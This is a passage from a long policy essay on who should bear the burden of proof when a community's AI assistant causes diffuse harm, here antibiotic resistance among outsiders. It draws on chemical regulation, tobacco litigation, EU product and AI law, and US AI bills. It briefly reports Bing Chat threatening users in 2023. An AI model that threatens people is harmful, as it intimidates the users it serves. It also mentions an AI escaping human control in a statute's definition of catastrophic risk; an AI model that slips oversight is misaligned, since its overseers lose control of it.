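The standard of proof can affect whether communities build an AI at all. Small groups are probably the easiest to deter, because fewer people share the cost of a fine or a safety study. Groups that regard their AI as a religious duty may build it whatever the standard. A community that never built an AI because it feared a lawsuit will not appear in any record, so a regulator who sees few wrongful restrictions should also check whether communities are still launching new systems.

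Kaplow's more technical paper, *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012), suggests ways to reduce chilling without giving up deterrence. A legislature could raise the fine and require stronger evidence at the same time, which would deter harmful conduct as much as before while giving harmless actors less to fear. This works badly against a small community that could never pay a large fine. Authorities could instead inspect more systems and demand stronger evidence before they punish anyone. Inspections cost money, but they look promising for diffuse harm because an inspector who reads the logs can learn things that don't show up in a year's hospital count.

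The challenge applies mainly to fines and damages for past conduct. For licences, injunctions and other decisions about the future, Kaplow's own analysis is close to Kaplan's formula. The regulator combines the probability of harm with the size of the harms and benefits. For example, an examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before letting her carry hazardous substances than before giving her an ordinary licence. The regulator in the antibiotics case can therefore mostly rely on the threshold when deciding whether to change the assistant. She should still allow for chilling, since communities will hesitate to invest in a system she may soon restrict.

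Applying Kaplow's approach to fines also raises a moral objection, because it could justify fining a probably harmless community to deter others. Kaplow judges rules by their effects on everyone's welfare, but a community could reasonably reply that it is entitled to be judged on its own conduct. His approach also requires information that nobody has. He admits that the relevant quantities are hard to find out, and there seem to be no figures on how many communities would abandon an AI because of a standard of proof.

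### When the only evidence is a number

All of this assumes that a high enough probability amounts to proof, but many people disagree when the probability comes from statistics alone. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 300 tickets. They sue John, who was in the crowd, with no other evidence against him. The chance that he got in without paying is 70%, well above what the preponderance standard requires, yet most people think he should win. Most would think he should lose if a police officer who is right 70% of the time testified that she saw him climb the fence. *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* traces the puzzle, known as the *gatecrasher paradox*, to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

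One leading explanation, which Ross associates with David Enoch and colleagues, is that proof has to be *sensitive* to the truth, meaning that the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false. If John had bought a ticket, the officer would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the ticket figures would have been practically the same.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to this explanation and argues that it has an implausible consequence. Suppose a court convicts an innocent woman on excellent but misleading evidence. The evidence was not sensitive, because it pointed to her even though the claim against her was false. If proof requires sensitivity, every court that convicts an innocent person has broken the rules of proof and is at fault. But courts sometimes make mistakes after doing everything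 right.

In *Justice in epistemic gaps*, Ross (2021) thinks philosophers have worried too much about unfairness to defendants. Drawing on lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence, he argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistical evidence alone. Dismissing the claim of someone in Judith Sindell's position, who cannot tell which company injured her, can be a serious injustice. It seems similarly unfair to dismiss the outsiders' claim because they cannot show which patients the assistant injured.

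Sensitivity is still a useful test for sorting the outsiders' evidence, even if it doesn't define proof. Their hospital count passes reasonably well, because it would probably have been nearer 80 than 96 if the assistant were harmless. If they had no count and argued only that eight out of ten such assistants elsewhere had raised infections, the community would be in John's position, because that figure would be the same whether or not this assistant was harmful.

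Kaplow thinks decisions about the future should nevertheless take such base rates into account, just as a doctor reading a test result considers how common the disease is. He is right that ignoring them would lead to worse decisions on average, but a careful community should not lose its assistant because others were careless. The regulator can respect both points by using the base rate to justify ordering the community to open its logs, which is a small burden, and requiring evidence about this assistant before doing anything more drastic.

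### Ten claims against one community

A standard of proof that is fair for one claim may not be fair for many. Suppose the standard is strict enough that a harmless community has a 5% chance of losing a case. If ten groups of outsiders bring independent claims, the community has a 40% chance of at least one wrongful restriction, because the risks accumulate as they did with the twenty alleged harms. Making the outsiders specify their claims in advance does not solve this, because all ten groups may have done so.

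The numbers are worse under a preponderance standard, where the regulator restricts the assistant whenever harm seems more likely than not. In the earlier calculation, she would restrict a harmless assistant in about one year out of five. If she held a new hearing every year and looked only at that year's count, a harmless assistant would have an 89% chance of being restricted at least once in ten years.

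She could restore the 5% risk by allowing each of the ten claims only a 0.5% chance of wrongly succeeding. But outsiders relying on a single year's count would then need 105 infections instead of 96, and they would detect a real 20% rise only about one time in five instead of one in two. The tenth group would also face a much harder test only because nine unrelated groups had sued.

It would be better to hear related claims together and judge them on all the evidence to date. Claims that rely on the same hospital count will tend to succeed or fail together anyway. A joint hearing also spares the community the cost of defending itself ten times, which could ruin a small group even if it won every case. As the three-year count showed, pooling several years of evidence also makes a real effect much easier to detect.

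## What has happened where one side carried the burden?

Kaplow objected that people adjust to a rule of proof long before any hearing. Chemicals law gives some evidence of how. For decades the United States made its regulator prove that a chemical was dangerous. The European Union has made manufacturers supply safety data first since 2007.

### Tens of thousands of untested chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical only if it could prove that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without testing them. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, EPA had by then ordered tests on fewer than 200 of these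 chemicals, reviewed about 2% and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

Most of the 62,000 chemicals may be harmless, so the small number of restrictions does not by itself mean that the law failed, but few of the chemicals had been checked. In 1998 EPA looked for six basic kinds of screening data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found all six for about 7% and none for 43%.

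EPA could order the missing tests only after finding, with supporting evidence, that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that both production and exposure were substantial. Officials told GAO that a testing rule could take two to ten years. Companies had to tell EPA immediately if they came across signs of a substantial risk, but a company that ran no tests would have no results to report. The law therefore clearly gave companies a reason to avoid testing, though GAO does not claim that they avoided it for this reason.

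The same Act treated new chemicals differently, which allows a comparison within one country and one agency. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. It did not have to test the chemical first, but if EPA had too little data and thought there might be an unreasonable risk, the agency could limit production until the data arrived. By 2005, EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. There had been five restrictions among the 62,000 old ones.

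Part of that gap has other causes. Many of the actions were mild, and a new chemical has no established customers who will fight for it. In more than 1,600 cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after EPA had said it planned to require tests or other controls. An EPA official explained that companies might doubt they would recover the cost of testing. Companies presumably gave up some harmless chemicals, which is the chilling effect Kaplow describes.

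### The asbestos ban of 1989

In 1979 the EPA began work on a rule for asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. It reviewed more than a hundred studies and in 1989 issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban.

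The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic. EPA lost mainly over the remedy. The Act required the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, so the court held that EPA had to show that labels, workplace controls and other milder options would not be enough. But EPA had compared the ban only with no further regulation. It had also declined to assess the substitutes, although some were known carcinogens and credible evidence indicated that replacement brakes without asbestos could cause more road deaths. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life.

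Some of this reasoning was sound. Steel would also want a regulator to count the side effects of a restriction, and the court required EPA to study substitutes only after an opponent had produced credible evidence against those substitutes. But together, the demands were so hard to meet that EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the Act. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a dead letter, and in 2013 GAO still counted only five restricted chemicals.

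The outsiders in the antibiotics example could fail in the same way under such a law. They would lose if they had compared a shutdown only with doing nothing, even after proving that the assistant caused 16 infections a year. They would also need estimates for the laboratory-test order and for published logs, and each estimate costs money.

### The law since 2016

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement, and it required EPA to review existing chemicals and made it easier for the agency to order tests. EPA still has to show an unreasonable risk. In 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the kind of asbestos then still in commercial use, and most uses of methylene chloride, a common solvent. The Fifth Circuit decided cases on both rules in the autumn of 2026.

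EPA had spent ten years on methylene chloride. Its rule banned 40 uses and set strict workplace requirements for 13 others. On 15 September a federal court threw out the rule because EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. The National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls this the first time a federal court has interpreted the substance of these provisions since TSCA was reformed.

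The asbestos ban survived two months later because none of its challengers had proved standing, so EPA did not have to prove its case. In the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while a trade union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. The court dismissed all the challenges. The industry associations had barely mentioned standing in their opening brief. The union and the health groups had relied on general claims about a higher risk of exposure, which the judges found insufficient, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

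Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that EPA's ban is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal. It survived 47 years after EPA started work on asbestos, and only because its opponents failed to meet a burden of their own. A burden of proof tends to protect whatever is already in place, whether the many untested chemicals on the market in 1979 or the asbestos ban in 2026.

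The rules may soon change again. In September 2025 EPA proposed leaving some uses of a chemical and some kinds of exposure out of its reviews, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), and committees in both houses of Congress have drafted amendments to the Act.

EPA has had more success under a law with a lower standard. The federal law on cleaning up polluted sites covers substances that "may" present a substantial danger. In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld EPA's decision to list two industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, under that law. EPA still had to justify its decision. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* explains that the agency had to show only a possibility of substantial danger, though the risk had to be "serious and real, not hypothesized".

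### Doubt as a product

When the accuser has to prove harm, the accused only has to keep the evidence from looking conclusive, and the tobacco industry did this deliberately. A 1969 industry memo contains the line "Doubt is our product," which Medical Xpress quotes in *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The memo is part of a nine-page proposal from the files of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* lists the proposal with its archive numbers. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies, so historians can check the industry's intentions in its own records.

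In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging "objective scientific research" as the only way to settle the question. SourceWatch reproduces the memo from the text of a racketeering case against the companies. The industry also paid for research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) draws on internal documents to examine how company lawyers helped choose the projects. The lawyers' role suggests that the research had some aim other than finding out whether smoking kills people.

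Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, said that when sick smokers later sued, the tobacco companies switched to arguing that "everyone knew but no one had proof", so smokers had only themselves to blame.

Panzer's memo creates a problem for a regulator, because an honest request for more research sounds the same as a tactical one. A community that asks her to wait for three years of hospital counts has a good statistical reason, but it also keeps its assistant in the meantime. She could learn something from whether the community offers to open its logs while she waits. Nothing in the tobacco files suggests that a congregation or a patients' association would behave as the cigarette companies did, and few communities would have the money to do so.

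### "No data, no market"

Under the EU's REACH regulation, whose slogan is "no data, no market", companies must register and supply data about chemicals that they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. When the ten-year phase-in period for existing chemicals ended in 2018, companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over*. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* reports about 18,900 first registrations and 45,200 updates in the five years to 2025.

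Many of the files have gaps. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency made 214 compliance checks, covering about 1,200 registrations, and sent 208 requests for more data. It mostly picked substances that had raised concern, so the failure rate among all files is probably lower. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency received 241 replies that year, some to older requests, and judged 70% sufficient. In Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, most files still contained little data at the end of 2025. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* attributes this to transitional rules that let companies supply the data later.

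A company that has to supply data to stay on the market has a reason to supply only the minimum, and somebody still has to check the data. REACH also shifts less of the burden than its slogan suggests, because it moves the burden of production much further than the burden of persuasion. Companies must produce the data, but an authority that wants to restrict a chemical generally still has to show that the risk is unacceptable. A company has to apply for permission and justify continued use only when the chemical is on a list of especially dangerous substances.

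The EU's list of restrictions has roughly seventy entries, compared with the five chemicals or groups that EPA had restricted before the 2016 reform. The burden of proof explains at most part of the difference. Many of the European entries come from older laws, and the EU decided to ban asbestos in 1999, eight years before REACH took effect. American regulators also faced the "least burdensome" test and a demanding appeals court. The two systems also overlap, because many companies sell on both sides of the Atlantic. American industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that they would not object to giving EPA the data they had to give the Europeans.

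Counts of registrations and restrictions do not measure illness. But the comparison supports the more modest conclusion that making companies supply data produces far more of it than making a regulator extract it.

Testing burdens small firms most, because a test costs the same however little of the chemical a firm sells. REACH eases this burden by requiring less data for smaller quantities and charging small firms lower fees. It also has companies that sell the same chemical submit their data jointly. Companies may opt out of joint submission, but ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* reports that almost all of the 13 files from companies that had opted out broke the rules.

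Small communities could share costs too. If fifty communities of 400 people used the same open-weight model and split a $400,000 study, each member would pay $20 instead of $1,000. But the study would cover only the risks of the shared model, not the values each community had added, which are what the outsiders object to in the antibiotics dispute.

### Russia's ban on the Jehovah's Witnesses

In 2017 Russia declared the Jehovah's Witnesses an extremist organisation. It dissolved their administrative centre and 395 other bodies, seized property and prosecuted believers. Russian courts had also banned their literature and website. As the accusers, the authorities would ordinarily have had to prove their claims, but the courts accepted very weak proof.

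In *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian courts had not given relevant and sufficient reasons for banning Jehovah's Witnesses' publications. The courts had also not kept the proceedings adversarial, so the believers had no fair chance to contest the evidence. The central flaw, as Human Rights Without Frontiers summarises it in *Strasbourg rules Russia's ban on Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017 is unlawful*, was that the courts had relied on biased reports by experts whom the police and prosecutors had selected, instead of reviewing the publications impartially.

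The publications presented the Witnesses' faith as superior to others. According to Law and Pluralism's *Taganrog LRO and others v. Russia*, the European judges answered that almost every religion makes this claim. Such evidence would look the same if the group were harmless, so it is not sensitive in the sense used by Enoch and his colleagues. The judges also found Russia's definition of extremism so broad that officials could prosecute people for the content of their beliefs alone. Who has to prove harm hardly matters under a law that does not require any particular harm.

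The judgment required Russia to release 91 prisoners, pay about €3.5 million in damages, and either return the property or pay some €60 million more. According to The Moscow Times (2022), Russia was unlikely to comply. The ruling that the evidence had been inadequate came five years after the ban and may never have any practical effect for the Witnesses.

Russia is an extreme case, and a regulator in a country with independent courts may not behave the same way. But even a fair-minded regulator could let one side choose all the experts or accept a vague allegation such as "social harm", as happened in Russia. A community needs protection against both mistakes, even where the outsiders formally carry the burden of proof.

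### Who gains under each rule

None of these cases involved an AI system, so we can only infer what they imply for a community's AI. They suggest that delay benefits whichever side gets its way during the dispute. Companies could sell old chemicals for decades while EPA gathered proof. Under REACH, a company that wants to sell a new chemical loses money until it registers, but sellers of existing chemicals could keep selling during the ten-year phase-in.

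In the antibiotics example, the community gains from delay if the assistant stays on during the hearing, whichever side has the burden of proof. If the community needs approval before launch, each further study makes its members wait another year for the assistant. The outsiders lose nothing by the delay, so they have a reason to keep asking for studies, and a company that sells a rival chatbot might pay for research that raises doubts about the community's assistant.

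The burden also affects who has a reason to withhold data. If the outsiders must prove harm, a community may decide it is safer not to keep logs, much as a chemical company under the 1976 Act could avoid unfavorable results by not testing. If the community must prove safety, it will want records but may show only the favorable ones. An assistant that adds 10% to infections has about a 5% chance of passing the earlier safety test in any one year, but about a 23% chance if the community can pick its best result from five years. The outsiders' side can also withhold data, because their hospitals hold the infection counts that the community needs to prove safety.

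Paying for evidence is easier for people who are already organised. If an infection costs $60,000, an outsider's extra risk of 4 in 100,000 costs her an average of $2.40 a year. The total for all 400,000 outsiders is $960,000 a year, more than enough to justify a $400,000 study, but no single outsider would pay for it. Each community member also has little at stake, only $12 a year, but the community has a council that can collect the money. If the outsiders bear the burden of proof, the study may never happen unless a health authority pays for it. If the community bears it, a small community may give up its AI rather than pay for the study, because an assistant worth $12 a year to each of 400 members is worth only $4,800 a year in total.

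Outsiders who do organise can still wait a long time. Opponents of fluoride in drinking water petitioned EPA in 2016 to ban it under the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA refused, so they sued, and after two trials a judge agreed that fluoride at the usual concentration posed an unreasonable risk. An appeals court set that ruling aside in May 2026, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Food and Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. A draft bill would now remove the public's right to petition for such a rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, and let people ask only that EPA consider giving a chemical priority for review.

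## Where do AI laws and policy proposals put the burden?

Legislators have begun to write rules about who must prove what in disputes over AI, mostly with large companies and their customers in mind. Several of these rules could apply to a community's AI, but few cover diffuse harm.

### A patient's claim under EU product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for damage from a defective product even if it took every care. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Suppose a company runs the antibiotics assistant for the community and charges for it, so that the directive clearly applies, and one of the 96 infected outsiders sues. She can claim even though she never used the assistant,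 because anyone who suffers damage can.

Under Article 10 of the directive, the claimant has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. National law sets the standard of proof. The directive eases her burden in several ways.

She can first ask for evidence, and Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence it has once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible. According to the directive's preamble, this includes documents the company has to compile for the purpose, such as a table of how often the assistant recommended antibiotics. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider third parties, such as the members whose medical details are in the logs. The company can ask for the patient's evidence in return, but Article 9 doesn't cover evidence that third parties hold, so the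 company would need some other rule to obtain the hospitals' infection counts.

She then has to show that the assistant is defective, meaning it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, courts should ask what the public at large may expect, though they also consider the needs of the intended users. So neither the community's willingness to accept the risk nor a warning about resistance decides whether the assistant is defective. A court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the assistant breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

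The presumption about disclosure does not apply to a company that never kept logs, because it has nothing to withhold. Such a company faces a presumption only if some other law required it to keep logs. A company with no such duty still has a reason to keep few records.

The patient also gets help with causation. If she proves the defect, and her injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the court presumes that too, as long as she shows it is likely. This lowers the standard of proof, because the preamble notes that national courts often require a high degree of probability. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, and the preamble describes the aim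 as helping claimants without reversing the burden of proof.

None of this removes the one-in-six problem. The patient cannot show that the assistant is a likely cause of her infection, because it probably wasn't the cause. She might do better with the presumption for typical injuries, since a court could reason that resistant infections are what an assistant that recommends antibiotics too freely would produce, but it could as easily reason that most such infections in the area have other causes.

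Even if the court presumed the link, the company could reply that the assistant caused at most 16 of the 96 infections. If the court upheld the presumption in every case despite that reply, the company would pay $5.76 million, at $60,000 a patient, although 16 infections account for only $960,000 of that. The company would pay nothing if its reply succeeded every time. The directive has no rule for paying each patient a sixth of her loss.

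Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on what the presumptions mean.

### Harms that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover a raised risk of harm, so the healthy outsider has no claim. A neighbour who loses sleep over the assistant can claim only if her distress amounts to a medically recognised condition. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves either. If a community's job-matching AI ranked outsiders slightly lower than members, the outsiders would have to rely on other laws.

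The rules are more favorable to claims of cumulative harm. A company is no less liable when a third party also contributed to the damage. If a patient showed that the assistant helped cause her infection, the company could not reduce its liability by arguing that her doctors were also careless.

The directive is least useful for harm that has not happened yet, because it provides compensation, not orders to stop. Nobody could use it to protect the last-resort drug, and even a patient who fell ill after the drug failed might be too late to claim. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. The limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, but a new infection in the twelfth year is not one of them. The patient would probably have to argue that a later substantial change to the assistant had restarted the ten-year period.

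A claimant's rights may also depend on where she lives. Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By about August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there might get the presumption more easily. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed.

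### When the community runs the assistant itself

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and under its preamble, supply by non-profit organisations generally counts as non-commercial. A congregation that adapts an open model and gives it to its members would probably be exempt if the model's licence is open enough to qualify.

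A community that doesn't charge for its AI is not necessarily exempt. A company's free product still counts as commercial, and so, in general, does software supplied in exchange for personal data. If the congregation sold its members' health questions to a research firm, it could lose the exemption. A region that offered the same assistant through a public health service might also be liable, because the preamble treats products made for publicly funded services as having a business character. The outsiders' rights would then depend on how the community had organised and funded its AI, even though neither affects how many people the AI makes ill. A community that says it never put a product on the market has to prove it.

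A commercial user who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on new examples, can count as its manufacturer if the change is *substantial*. Unless product-safety law sets another test, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new risk or increases an existing one. Retraining a cautious chatbot to recommend antibiotics freely seems to qualify. The community could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed, but that would be difficult if its own training had produced the advice.

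The community might also argue that its assistant supplies information, which is not a product according to the preamble. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of printed advice in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the preamble expressly counts AI systems as products, and the assistant, unlike a newspaper, composes its advice for each member. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the assistant's advice like the newspaper's.

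### The fault rules that the EU abandoned

Where the product rules don't apply, outsiders must rely on national laws about fault, which usually require them to prove both carelessness and causation. The EU had planned to help them with an AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims about AI. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces a passage of the draft product directive that refers to this companion directive. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

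The main presumption in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have linked the defendant's fault to the AI's output. If a claimant proved the fault and showed that it had probably influenced the output, the court could have presumed that it did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her damage.

In the antibiotics example, that presumption would have helped prove what good logs can show, but not the link between the assistant's recommendations and an outsider's infection. The proposal's withdrawal therefore hurt the outsiders less than it hurt people whom an AI injures directly.

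### Duties that arise before anyone is hurt

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals mainly with what developers must do in advance. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. If it fails, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still sell the model.

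This law clearly puts the burden on the developer without requiring any proof of harm. Systemic risk covers diffuse harm, since it includes effects on public health that can spread widely. But computing power is a poor guide to the danger that worries the outsiders, because the assistant could recommend antibiotics too freely whether it ran on a small model or a huge one.

A community that fine-tunes someone else's model is unlikely to take on these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the community trains it on 50 million more. Computing power rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so the community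 uses about 1/300,000 of the original computing power. It would need to train on about five trillion tokens to reach a third.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk *systems* are more likely to affect the antibiotics assistant. Software that recommends treatment to individual patients may count as a medical device, and many medical devices that use AI are high-risk under the Act. Someone who changes a general chatbot's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, even if the change needed little computing power. These rules can cover a system that an organisation builds for its own use, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. A congregation outside the product directive could therefore still come under the AI Act.

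If the high-risk rules applied, the community would have to assess foreseeable health risks, keep technical records and make the system log its operation. It would have to show before launch that it had met these requirements. It would not have to prove that the assistant causes no extra infections, but the paperwork alone might be too much for a far smaller community, such as one of 400 people. The logging duty would also help outsiders with a product claim against a commercial provider, because a court would then presume the product defective if the log was missing.

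### American lawsuits

In the United States, people who say that a chatbot harmed them have mostly used ordinary product-liability and negligence law. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her case, allowing product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, brought a similar suit against OpenAI in August 2025.

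These claimants will find causation hard to prove, but unlike the outsiders, they know who was hurt and have the conversations. The Florida judge's distinction could also help a community, which might argue that the outsiders object to the belief in self-treatment that its assistant expresses. The outsiders would do better to challenge a design choice, such as the lack of any prompt to get a laboratory test.

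### California and Illinois

California came close to changing the rules of proof for such suits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have had private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted this. Claimants in negligence cases already must prove a lack of care, so the presumption would have made an existing burden heavier. It would have favoured developers that could afford certification. A certificate for an ordinary chatbot would presumably not have protected a community that had retrained it.

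The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the presumption. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for approving independent auditors. No developer or user has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

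The signed law therefore changes neither the burden nor the standard of proof. It might still influence cases, because a community with a good audit could show it to a jury. But the outsiders could point out that an audit of internal controls provides little evidence about infections among neighbours.

Illinois requires more, but only of much larger developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, places its main duties on companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must produce information about safety but don't have to convince anyone that their models are safe.

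A small community could conceivably come under the Act's lighter duties. The 10^26 total includes the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so on a literal reading, a congregation that slightly adjusted a very large open model might count as a "frontier developer" and have to publish a short report about the model. The more natural reading is that the term refers to whoever used all that computing power. The choice of reading matters little because the Act's main civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

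The outsiders' harm would not count in any case. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a *single incident*. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised criminal conduct, or an escape from human control. Sixteen infections a year is below the 50-person threshold, and 160 over ten years would not be a single incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, though the Act does not affect people's rights under other laws.

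Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would make it harder to hold frontier developers liable for the gravest harms. As the General Assembly printed it, a developer that had published a safety protocol and met other conditions would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Proof of carelessness would not be enough. The bill covers developers of very large models, so it would not protect the community, and outsiders with a claim against both the developer and the community might find the community easier to sue.

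### How much evidence should policymakers wait for?

When Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues had made a similar case that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures.

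Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard of evidence too high makes policymakers systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily train a language model not to insult a group, but such models still show subtler biases in how they describe different groups. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was.

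The argument about measurement fits the antibiotics dispute well. An assistant that gave one member a fatal dose would leave clear evidence, while one that raised infections from 80 to 96 could go unnoticed for years. If policymakers demand equally strong evidence of both, they will act on the first harm more often even when the second is worse. The argument about disclosure also fits, though a small community without logs may not know what its assistant did, whereas Microsoft chose not to say.

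Casper and colleagues also warn that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. This example supports taking the last-resort drug seriously before it fails. But it doesn't help a regulator decide which untested worries deserve attention, because every harmless system has a clean record too.

They are less persuasive about motives. They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies, and they compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not weaken the argument for demanding evidence.

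Despite their papers' titles, both sides want policy to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that do this, and list 15 goals for them. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance through more transparency and monitoring after release. Under either position, a regulator could order the community to open its logs even if the evidence were fairly weak. The two sides would differ more over a shutdown, where the earlier cost calculation also supports asking for more proof.

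The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the underlying difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, and those who wait may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is a little easier for a regulator dealing with a single community, because she can reverse a mistaken order more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law for a whole industry. The community's members still have to live with the mistaken order until she reverses it.

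Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2025 article, object to restrictions based on speculative risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), as Casper and colleagues quote it, they call estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". In an essay the same year, they argued that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

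A community could use both points against anyone who wanted to close its assistant because of fears about AI in general. They would protect it much less against the claim about the 16 infections, because hospitals have counted such infections for years and the biology of resistance does not depend on worldview. The forecast about the last-resort drug falls between these two cases. Bacteria have become resistant to other drugs, so regulators have past cases to learn from, but they may have none that show how much one assistant speeds up the process.

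## Can the burden be divided between the two sides?

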